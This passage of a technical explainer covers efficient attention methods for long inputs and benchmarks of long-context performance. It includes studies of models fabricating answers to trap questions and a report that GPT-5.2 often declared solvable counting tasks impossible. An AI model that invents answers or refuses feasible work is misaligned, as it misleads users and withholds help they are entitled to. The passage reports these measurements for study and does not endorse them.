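DeepSeek's sparse attention is a method of this kind. DeepSeek introduced it in September 2025 with the model V3.2-Exp. Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, describes how it works. For each new token, a layer does the following:

1. A small component, the lightning indexer, computes several short query vectors for the new token and compares each with a short key vector for every earlier token.
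2. It replaces negative dot products with zero and adds up the rest, using weights that depend on the new token.
3. The layer keeps the tokens with the highest totals, for example 2,048 out of 128,000.
4. All the attention heads in the layer then apply ordinary softmax attention to these tokens only.

The table shows the first two steps with invented numbers. The new token is "she" in the article about the factory, and the indexer has two query vectors, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

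| Earlier token | First dot product | Second dot product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 3 | 1 | 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 |
| plant | −2 | 4 | 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 |
| log | 1 | −1 | 0.7 × 1 + 0 = 0.7 |

If the layer could keep only one token, it would keep "Okafor", however far back the name was. But the indexer has to learn which tokens will matter, and the attention heads can't attend to a token that the indexer leaves out.

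At 131,072 tokens, keeping only 2,048 tokens reduces the main attention calculation for the last token to 1/64 of full attention's, and at a million tokens to about 1/490. Total computation still grows quadratically because the indexer scores every earlier token. If scoring a token takes a twentieth of the computation full attention would use on it, the total at 131,072 tokens is about 6.6% of full attention's, and it stays above 5% however long the text. Some later models lower this minimum by using one layer's selection in several layers.

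Ding reports that the method cut the cost of training and running the model on long texts by more than half, and that the model performed about as well as its full-attention predecessor on standard tests of short and long inputs. Most large Chinese developers of open models have since adopted a version of the method.

| Developer | What the model selects | First model | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Single tokens | V3.2-Exp | September 2025 |
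| Zhipu AI | Single tokens, by DeepSeek's method | GLM-5 | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | Blocks of tokens | M3 | 2026 |
| Alibaba | Blocks of four tokens | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August 2026 |
| Tencent | Single tokens, by DeepSeek's method | Hy4 Preview | August 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Single tokens, in a model that also uses linear attention | Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 |

### A limit on selecting tokens

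Ding doubts that this was wise, and proves a limit that needs no unproven assumption and holds for average inputs as well as the worst ones. The task is Andreev's function, which takes a table of N bits and a coded address, combines information from the whole input to find a position in the table, and returns the entry there. With a table of eight bits, the address has three blocks of two bits each. If the blocks are 10, 11 and 01, the model computes whether each contains an odd number of ones, which gives 1, 0 and 1. It then reads 101 as the binary number 5 and returns the entry at position 5.

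A transformer with two layers of full attention can do this perfectly. Ding compares it with a model of L layers in which each token selects k others by comparing pairs of tokens, as DeepSeek's indexer does. On random inputs, such a model does barely better than guessing if k is well below N^(1/(L−1)), even when information from every token could reach the output. Ding likens the task to debugging, where a programmer traces calls through many files to find the faulty function and then has to read it.

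However, the limit disappears quickly as layers are added. For a table of a million bits, a two-layer model would have to select almost everything, but a three-layer model needs a k of only about 1,000. Ding also proves that a sparse model can compute the function exactly when k^(L−1) is larger than N. With three layers, DeepSeek's k of 2,048 meets this condition, since 2,048² is about 4.2 million. Large models have dozens of layers, so they should be able to compute this function. The theorem could still matter for a task that chains many such lookups, because each lookup might need more layers.

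Ding also suggests that sparse attention might explain why open models have fallen further behind closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated the lag at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and the trend for open models with sparse attention implies a lag of about six months by late 2026. The evidence for a causal link is weak, although the timing fits. Ding accepts that differences in computing power and training data also contribute. The closed models may not use full attention either.

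### Kimi Linear

Linear attention, as in Performer, compresses the earlier text into a fixed-size table instead of selecting from it. For a head of size 128, the table has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, as many as full attention stores for the keys and values of 64 tokens.

A table this small fills up, so it matters how the model writes to it. Suppose one key stands for "head of safety at the plant". The factory article first pairs it with Okafor, whose value is 5, and later with Dana Reyes, whose value is 8. The simplest form of linear attention adds the two, so looking up the key returns 13, which is neither of them. Kimi Linear, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October 2025, uses a correction called the delta rule. Before writing, the head looks up what the table already holds for the key, and it adds only a fraction β of the difference:

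new entry = old entry + β × (new value − old entry)

The entry changes from 5 to 8 with β = 1, and to 6.5 with β = 0.5. The model computes β from the current token and also learns how fast different parts of the table should fade. The rule keeps the table current, but if someone later asks who ran safety before April, Okafor may no longer be in the table.

Moonshot therefore kept full attention in one layer out of four, where the model can still look up any earlier token exactly. This cuts the KV cache by about 75%, because only those layers need a cache that grows with the text. The full-attention layers still take quadratic time, so for very long texts the attention computation approaches a quarter of what it would be with full attention in every layer. Moonshot reported that, with a million tokens in context, the model generated text up to six times as fast as a full-attention model.

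Moonshot trained a full-attention model with the same recipe as Kimi Linear, and reported that Kimi Linear did better on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. This comparison is much fairer than most of those from 2020, but it is limited by scale, since both models had 48 billion parameters and used only about 3 billion of them for each token.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, released a year later, still uses Kimi Linear's linear attention but replaces full attention with DeepSeek's token selection, according to Ding. Moonshot has kept the layers that can look up individual tokens, but they no longer attend to every token.

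### MiniMax from M1 to M3

MiniMax's experience shows why scale matters in such comparisons. Its models of early and mid-2025, MiniMax-Text-01 and M1, used linear attention in seven layers out of eight and full attention in the eighth. M2, released in October 2025, used full attention throughout. MiniMax (2025) explained the change in *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

During the development of Text-01, the mixed design looked as good as full attention on popular benchmarks for general knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH), math (MATH) and long texts (LongBench). Smaller test models gave the same result. Only larger models showed "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", in which one fact leads to the next. Kimi Linear has about a tenth as many parameters as M1, so Moonshot's favorable results do not rule out a similar problem in a larger model.

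MiniMax then built substitute tests for this weakness and improved the mixed design until it seemed to match full attention on them. But it did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in an even larger model, or whether the design had other weaknesses it had not thought to test. The design was meant to save computation, but answering these questions would have taken a lot of it, because the harder the task, the more computation an experiment needs to distinguish a real difference from chance.

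MiniMax also tried converting a model trained with full attention to a mixture of full attention and sliding windows. Performance got noticeably worse as the text got longer, whether the two were assigned to different layers or mixed within each layer. According to MiniMax's analysis, some attention heads learn early in training to fetch information from distant text, and later training hardly changes them. Developers could leave those heads with full attention, but MiniMax thought it nearly impossible to identify them all. Reformer's copying test had also suggested that converting a model from full attention hurts its performance.

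The remaining reasons were practical. In theory, linear attention becomes cheaper than full attention at a few thousand tokens, but existing software left much of the hardware idle while it moved data. MiniMax also listed three problems in running such a model:

- **Precision.** Linear attention is more sensitive to rounding, presumably because each error stays in the table. M1 had run into serious precision problems during reinforcement learning.
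- **Reusing earlier work.** Many requests begin with the same text, and full attention can reuse the stored keys and values of any shared opening. A linear-attention table mixes all the tokens together, so the software has to have saved a copy at the right point.
- **Guessing ahead.** To save time, a small model can propose several tokens for the large one to check. When the large model rejects some of them, full attention just drops their keys and values, but linear attention has to restore an earlier table.

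MiniMax considered all three solvable, and expected efficient attention to become more worthwhile as texts grew longer and hardware progress slowed. Its decision therefore reflected the tools and tests available in 2025. The post gives no scores for the multi-hop deficit or the sliding-window trial, so outsiders can't tell how large either loss was.

M3 returned to efficient attention, but of a different kind. In MiniMax's method, as Ding describes it, a layer gives each block of tokens a summary key, compares the new token with these summaries, and applies ordinary attention to the tokens in the highest-scoring blocks. Each group of heads that shares keys and values makes its own selection, whereas all the heads in a layer of DeepSeek's V3.2 share one. With blocks of 64 tokens, selecting from a million-token text would take only 15,625 comparisons per new token. The risk is that a summary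 may not reveal the one important word in a block.

Block selection avoids some of the earlier problems because it keeps every key and value and chooses among them, whereas linear attention compressed the earlier text and sliding windows cut it off. The KV cache therefore stays large, but the software can reuse it in the usual way for prompts that share an opening. M3 shows that MiniMax came to consider sparse attention good enough for a flagship model, but showing that the deficit in multi-hop reasoning has gone would require comparing M3 with a full-attention model trained in the same way.

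### SubQ Savant

On December 2, 2026, the company Subquadratic released a model that it says avoids quadratic computation altogether. According to Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026), Savant has a window of 4 million tokens and, like DeepSeek's models, selects which tokens to attend to by their content, but the computation needed for this selection grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Subquadratic does not explain in the announcement how the selection works.

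Subquadratic calculates that an attention layer processing the input needs 23 times less computation than full attention at 128,000 tokens and 575 times less at 4 million. The reported times fit linear growth. Savant takes 10.3 seconds to read a million tokens and produce its first output token, and 45 seconds for 4 million, or 4.4 times as long for four times the text. With quadratic growth, it would take 16 times as long.

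If the orthogonal vectors conjecture holds, a model with these properties cannot always find the least similar pair of documents in a single pass. This limit doesn't prevent it from doing well on ordinary tasks, so the test scores matter more. All the scores below come from Subquadratic, which compared Savant mostly with large companies' smaller, cheaper models.

| Test | What it measures | Savant | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
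|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER, 4 million tokens | Finding and collecting information | 92.6 | – | – | – |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning across several documents | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 84.2 |
| LongBench v2, 8,000 to 2 million tokens | Understanding long texts | 68 | – | – | – |
| Fin-RATE | Financial analysis | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 46.4 |
| DeepSWE | Programming | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | 66.6 |

The only result at the full 4 million tokens is for RULER, which mostly tests retrieval, the task a selection method should do best. The result is good evidence that Savant can find things in a very long text, but much weaker evidence that it retains the kind of reasoning ability that MiniMax's mixed models lost.

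Savant's score on AA-LCR is more relevant to that question, because the test requires combining facts from several documents. Savant came first, only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-6 Luna. But the other models took the same test, so its texts are presumably far shorter than 4 million tokens. LongBench v2 includes longer texts, up to about 2 million tokens, but Savant's score of 68 covers texts of all lengths and doesn't show how it did on the longer ones.

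None of these comparisons isolates the attention method, because the models also differ in size, data and training. A better test would be to train a second Savant with full attention, as Moonshot did for Kimi Linear, and compare the two on multi-hop questions at increasing lengths. Full attention would require 23 times as much computation per attention layer at 128,000 tokens, which a well-funded developer could probably manage, and 575 times as much at 4 million tokens.

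## Whether models use all the text that fits

A model with a window of 4 million tokens can accept that much text, but it may overlook a passage, or find every relevant passage and fail to combine them. Effective context, the length up to which a model performs a task well, depends on the task and on what score counts as good enough. On the OOLONG counting test, GPT-5 scored 84 out of 100 on inputs of 16,000 tokens, 76 on 32,000 and 61 on 64,000. Its effective context on that test is 16,000 tokens for a user who needs a score of 80 and 32,000 for one who needs 70, although its window holds 272,000.

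In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that models use information in the middle of a long input less reliably than information at the beginning or end. RULER (2024), a collection of 13 artificial tasks, showed that many models did poorly on inputs of 32,000 tokens, even though their advertised windows were at least that long. For the broader test in *ATLAS* (2026), Huang, Wang and colleagues left out RULER's counting tasks because the strongest models already had nearly perfect scores on them.

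### Finding, counting and following links

The simplest long-context tests ask a model to find one odd sentence in a long text. Mai and Attia, in *HELM Long Context*, describe a harder search test called MRCR. The model is given a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, such as "write a poem about tapirs", and gets a different poem each time. The model must then reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs. A keyword search would find all the tapir poems, but the model also has to work out which came second. In the hardest version, the user makes the same request eight times.

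OOLONG, which was also used to test the recursive models discussed earlier, tests how well models combine information from all passages. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built half of the benchmark from lists of short texts, each with a date and a user number. For example, a model might have to count the spam in a list of phone messages. The messages have no labels, so the model has to classify each one and keep a total. Harder questions concern only certain users, or compare the periods before and after a date. The other half uses transcripts of a Dungeons & Dragons show, with questions such as how many times the players rolled dice in an episode. Fans of the show had already compiled the answers by hand.

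GraphWalks, from OpenAI, tests whether a model can follow links. The input is a long list of one-way connections between points. Suppose it includes these five, scattered among thousands of others:

B → A, D → E, A → D, C → B, D → C

To find which points are exactly two steps from A, the model has to find the connection from A to D, then every connection that starts at D, which gives C and E. It cannot search for D's connections until it has found D. A contract can require the same kind of search when a clause uses a term whose definition refers to a schedule that refers to another clause.

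### How counting fails

The table shows OOLONG scores out of 100 for some of the models that Bertsch and colleagues tested.

| Model | Lists, 8K tokens | Lists, 32K | Lists, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 | 60.0 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
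| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 13.9 | 12.9 | 11.9 | 47.9 | 20.8 |

Mislabeling individual entries was not the models' main problem. When Bertsch and colleagues added the correct label to every entry in the lists, four models' scores rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was not consistently larger for longer lists.

Part of the decline comes from the scoring. A numerical answer that is off by e earns 0.75ᵉ of a point. A model that misses 1% of the entries it should count will be off by one when the correct number is 100 and by ten when it is 1,000. Its score falls from 0.75 to 0.06, even though its error rate is the same. Longer lists are also harder for anyone to count, so OOLONG does not isolate the effect of length.

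Many of the lowest scores came from attempts in which the model gave no answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output limit while reasoning in 64% of cases on lists of 256,000 tokens, a quarter of its window. Gemini 3 Pro did so in 45% of cases at that length but only 12% at 512,000 tokens, and Bertsch and colleagues could not explain the difference. DeepSeek R1 gave no answer in 56% of sampled attempts, often because it tried to label every entry in writing.

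GPT-5.2 tended to respond that the task was impossible. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted only 32% of the questions and got 53% of those right, or 17% of the total. GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 45% of those right, or 37% of the total. The newer model was more accurate on the questions it attempted, so its low score is partly due to how few it attempted.

Letting the model search the text did not solve the problem. On one or two transcripts, GPT-5 scored 16 to 18 points lower when it had up to five steps to search and run code than when it read the whole text.

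### What ATLAS measured

Huang and colleagues published ATLAS in May 2026. Its 6,438 questions cover eight abilities, most of them at eight lengths that double from 8,000 tokens to a million.

| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Reproduce the right one of eight similar replies (MRCR) |
| Aggregation | Count and compare list entries (OOLONG) |
| Reasoning | Follow connections between points (GraphWalks) |
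| Question answering | Pick out the passages that answer a question |
| Learning from examples | Classify a new item after reading many labeled ones |
| Code | Answer questions about large programs and repair them |
| Memory | Recall details from a long conversation |
| Overall assessment | Answer questions about long texts (LongBench v2 and AA-LCR) |

ATLAS scores each of the first seven abilities by the area under a curve. Huang and colleagues plot a model's score against input length, join the points with straight lines, and divide the area underneath by the width of the range. Between neighboring lengths a and b, with scores s(a) and s(b), the area is

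(b − a) × (s(a) + s(b)) / 2

Suppose a model scores 90 at every length up to 128,000 tokens and 50 at 256,000, 512,000 and a million. Its score is 90 for the range up to 128,000 and 57 for the whole range. Long inputs dominate the whole-range score because lengths from 512,000 to a million tokens make up half of the range.

Huang and colleagues then average the abilities within three groups: the first three in the table, the next four, and the overall assessment. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three averages:

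3 / (1/B + 1/C + 1/S)

where B, C and S are the averages in that order. A harmonic mean stays closer to the lowest number than an ordinary average does. A model with averages of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54 instead of 70.

Across 26 models, the final score fell by an average of 24.3% when the range grew from 128,000 to one million tokens. The table shows six of these models. The declines in the first two groups were calculated from the published averages.

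| Model | Final score to 128K | Final score to 1M | Decline | Decline in retrieval, aggregation and reasoning | Decline in the next four abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.1 | 70.5 | 8.5% | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 9.2% | 12% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 68.5 | 12.0% | 23% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.6 | 59.1 | 17.4% | 31% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.7 | 58.2 | 21.0% | 33% | 25% |
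| GLM-4.7 without reasoning | 39.9 | 15.8 | 60.5% | 61% | 78% |

The decline in the final score understates how much performance falls with length. The texts in the overall assessment keep their original lengths, so their average score is the same for both ranges, which narrows the gap between the two final scores. Each range also includes the short inputs. GLM-4.7's score fell 81%, from 30.1 at 128,000 tokens to 5.8 at a million.

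Some of the decline, however, comes from truncated inputs. When an input exceeded a model's window, Huang and colleagues removed its middle. They acknowledge that the sudden drops beyond 128,000 tokens reflect both weak use of long text and windows that are too short. The average of 24.3% therefore describes what users of these 26 models would get at such lengths, but it does not measure how badly models use text that fits.

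The final scores also hide large differences between abilities. Retrieval and question answering declined most. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 when the range was extended to a million tokens, while its score for learning from examples was still 98. Code scores fell much less in most models, perhaps because many programming questions depend on a small part of the program. Kimi K2.6 ranked 18th of 26 on the first group of abilities and 6th on the second, so a good score on either artificial or realistic tests does not guarantee a good score on the other.

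GPT-5.2 fell from fourth place to eighth when the range grew from 128,000 tokens to a million. This is better evidence that the choice of range matters than the change Huang and colleagues emphasize, in which Claude Opus 4.6 overtook Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two models were only 0.7 points apart in the shorter range and 2.0 points apart in the longer one, with margins of error of about 1.4 points on each score.

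ATLAS leaves out open-ended summarization, one of the most common reasons to give a model a long document. Huang and colleagues consider the available scoring methods unreliable, because the number of shared words is a poor measure of quality and scores given by a model depend on which version is used. ATLAS also has no task like the one about the servant and the letter.

### Invented answers

A model that cannot find the answer in a long text may make one up. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how often this happens, using 172 billion tokens of tests on 35 open models. A program filled a database with invented facts, then used templates to write documents from them. Because every fact in the documents came from the database, the program could score answers automatically and generate trap questions about people and things that appear in none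 of the documents. Any specific answer to a trap question is a fabrication.

Roig ran each model eight times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Of the 35 models, 26 could process both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Their accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points from the shorter length to the longer. Only Llama 3.2 1B improved, and it was wrong more than 70% of the time at both lengths.

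The table shows each model's best accuracy at any temperature and its lowest rate of fabricated answers to the trap questions, both in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, 32K | Accuracy, 128K | Accuracy, 200K | Fabrication, 32K | Fabrication, 128K | Fabrication, 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4 | 87.4 | – | 1.2 | 3.2 | – |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | – | 6.4 | 7.4 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
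| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.8 | 58.3 | – | 26.5 | 30.6 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | – | 41.7 | 53.9 | – |

Testing a model at only one length can be misleading. GLM 4.6 did well at 128,000 tokens, but at 200,000 tokens, which still fits in its context window, it invented answers to more than two-thirds of the trap questions.

Fabrication appears to explain less of the lost accuracy than Roig claims. At the temperatures that gave the best accuracy, fabrication rose in 19 of the 26 models between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median change across all 26 was an increase of about 3 points. Accuracy must therefore have fallen more on the other questions. It fell most on those that combine several documents. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, Qwen3 Coder 480B's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% on these questions and from 93% to 82% on questions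 about a single document.

Roig also reports that no model kept fabrication below 10% at 200,000 tokens. Five models had done so at 128,000, but four of them could not process the longer inputs. The fifth, Qwen3 Next, exceeded 10% by a quarter of a percentage point.

Long inputs also made some models repeat themselves until they reached the output limit. With 128,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely token, and in 2% at the highest temperature tested. People often recommend temperature zero for factual work, so this is a practical risk with long documents, and measuring accuracy on short ones would not reveal it.

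Roig's longer inputs contain more documents, so a question such as "How many of these contracts expire in June?" requires the model to check and count more contracts as well as read more text. Like OOLONG, the test cannot show how much of the decline comes from length itself.

### The same question in a longer input

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, made inputs longer without making the questions harder. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. One task gave the values of 50 variables and asked for the sum of three. The others were standard tests of school math, general knowledge and programming.

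When the filler consisted of essays, two small open models lost much of their accuracy even though they could still find the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24% lower than without filler. Replacing the essays with blank spaces generally reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

Du and colleagues then masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it. Only the distance between the evidence and the question differed from the short version. The table shows accuracy without filler and the change, in points, after adding masked tokens.

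| Task | Llama, no filler | 7,500 masked | 30,000 masked | Mistral 7B, no filler | 7,500 masked | 30,000 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | 97.0 | −35.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −11.0 | −34.0 |
| School math | 86.1 | −3.3 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −4.8 | −15.1 |
| General knowledge | 62.8 | −15.9 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −7.5 | −11.8 |
| Programming | 57.3 | −22.0 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −8.5 | −7.9 |

Distraction cannot explain these losses, because the models had nothing irrelevant to attend to. Du and colleagues also ran a version with blank spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points with 30,000 spaces, so distance between the evidence and the question cannot be the only cause either. The models could attend to these spaces, however. The two experiments show that distance and extra tokens can each lower accuracy, which is more specific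 than the title's claim about length alone.

The evidence is much weaker for larger models. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on adding variables, 1 point on general knowledge, 3 on programming and 7 on school math. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on school math. None of the paper's Claude figures is reliable, including a 68-point loss for one model on general knowledge, because the Claude results for two other tasks are identical at every length, which looks like a copying error.

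If length is the problem, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy in a new, short prompt. On school math problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays added, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two of RULER's question-answering tasks. Copying only works when the model can tell which passages matter. Recursive reading also benefits from shorter inputs, since each sub-call starts with an empty window.

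In a similar experiment, Dhara and Sheth (2026), *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, gave GPT-4.1 a fixed piece of evidence and added unrelated passages. As the input grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 30.5% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two documents. On SQuAD, whose answers come from one passage, it fell only from 63.5% to 57.0%. They conclude that multi-step reasoning is more fragile. But the fixed evidence was at most 256 tokens around the answer, which would often have left out the second fact that a HotpotQA question needs. With a single passage in the prompt, GPT-4.1 could guess that the answer was in it, and unrelated passages would have made that guess harder. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, and its inputs were far too short to test a million-token window.

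### Why accuracy falls

Researchers have proposed four main causes, and the experiments support them to different degrees.

The most familiar explanation is distraction, in which the attention weights of many unrelated tokens add up and leave less for the relevant text. Dhara and Sheth suggest a crude model in which the relevant text gets attention in proportion to its length, and accuracy on a question that needs k steps is proportional to that share raised to the power k. At 2,048 tokens, 256 tokens of evidence would get an eighth of the attention, and accuracy on two-step questions would fall to a sixty-fourth of what it is with the evidence alone. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by only about half, so trained models do not spread their attention evenly. A few passages that resemble the right one probably do more harm than a large amount of unrelated text. MRCR tests for this effect with eight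 nearly identical requests, and the same effect may explain why retrieval declined so much in ATLAS.

*Lost in the Middle* showed that the position of the evidence matters too. Du and colleagues' results with masked filler suggest that the distance between evidence and question matters, and like earlier researchers, they attribute this to the positions that models are trained on. Large distances are rare in training even when the texts are long. In a text of n tokens, only n − D pairs of tokens are D tokens apart. About a quarter of all pairs are separated by more than half the text's length, and only 1% by more than nine-tenths. Even a model trained on full windows of 128,000 tokens therefore gets little training in connecting the first page with the last.

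That practice also requires training data in which distant passages depend on each other, and long texts of this kind are scarce. Roig's results suggest that training matters more than size. The three largest Llama 3 models, with 70 to 405 billion parameters, each lost more than 26 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. Qwen3 Next, which uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token, lost 6 points. But the models differ in design as well as data, so either or both could explain the gap.

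Finally, a longer text can require more reasoning steps than a model can carry out. This explains OOLONG's results better than distraction does, because nearly every entry is relevant. In ATLAS, 11 of the 15 models that reason in writing before answering declined by less than 25%, while models that don't declined by 20% to 60%. But a higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5 nano on OOLONG's short lists and made almost no difference beyond 64,000 tokens, and DeepSeek R1 reasoned until it ran out of room.

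### The leading models of late 2026

The decline in finding passages has nearly disappeared in at least one model. Willison reports that on OpenAI's eight-request test, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on inputs of 512,000 to a million. According to CodingFleet, a website about AI coding tools, GPT-5.5 had scored 74.0% at a million tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score had fallen from 84.9% on inputs of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens to 26.3% at a million. The 2025 conclusions that models lose track of similar passages in long inputs therefore no longer hold for the best model on this test.

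Progress in counting has also been fast, but less even. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.4 on OOLONG's lists at 128,000 tokens, compared with 25.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, largely because it finished more of its answers. Its score was still almost a third lower than at 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 because it refused so often. A developer could probably fix the refusals without improving how the model reads.

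Following links was still difficult for the best models of early 2026. On GraphWalks at a million tokens, CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 58.5% for finding the points that lead directly to a given one, and at 45.4% for searching outward step by step, where each step depends on the one before. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 72.0% and about 40% on the same two tasks.

GPT-6 Astra's MRCR scores do not show whether counting and following links have improved as much as retrieval, because in ATLAS a model's retrieval score could fall by half while another ability stayed intact. The AA-LCR scores in the comparison with SubQ Savant, all above 80%, are more encouraging. They show that the models can connect documents, but they do not show how long the documents can get before performance drops, because AA-LCR does not vary the length of its texts.
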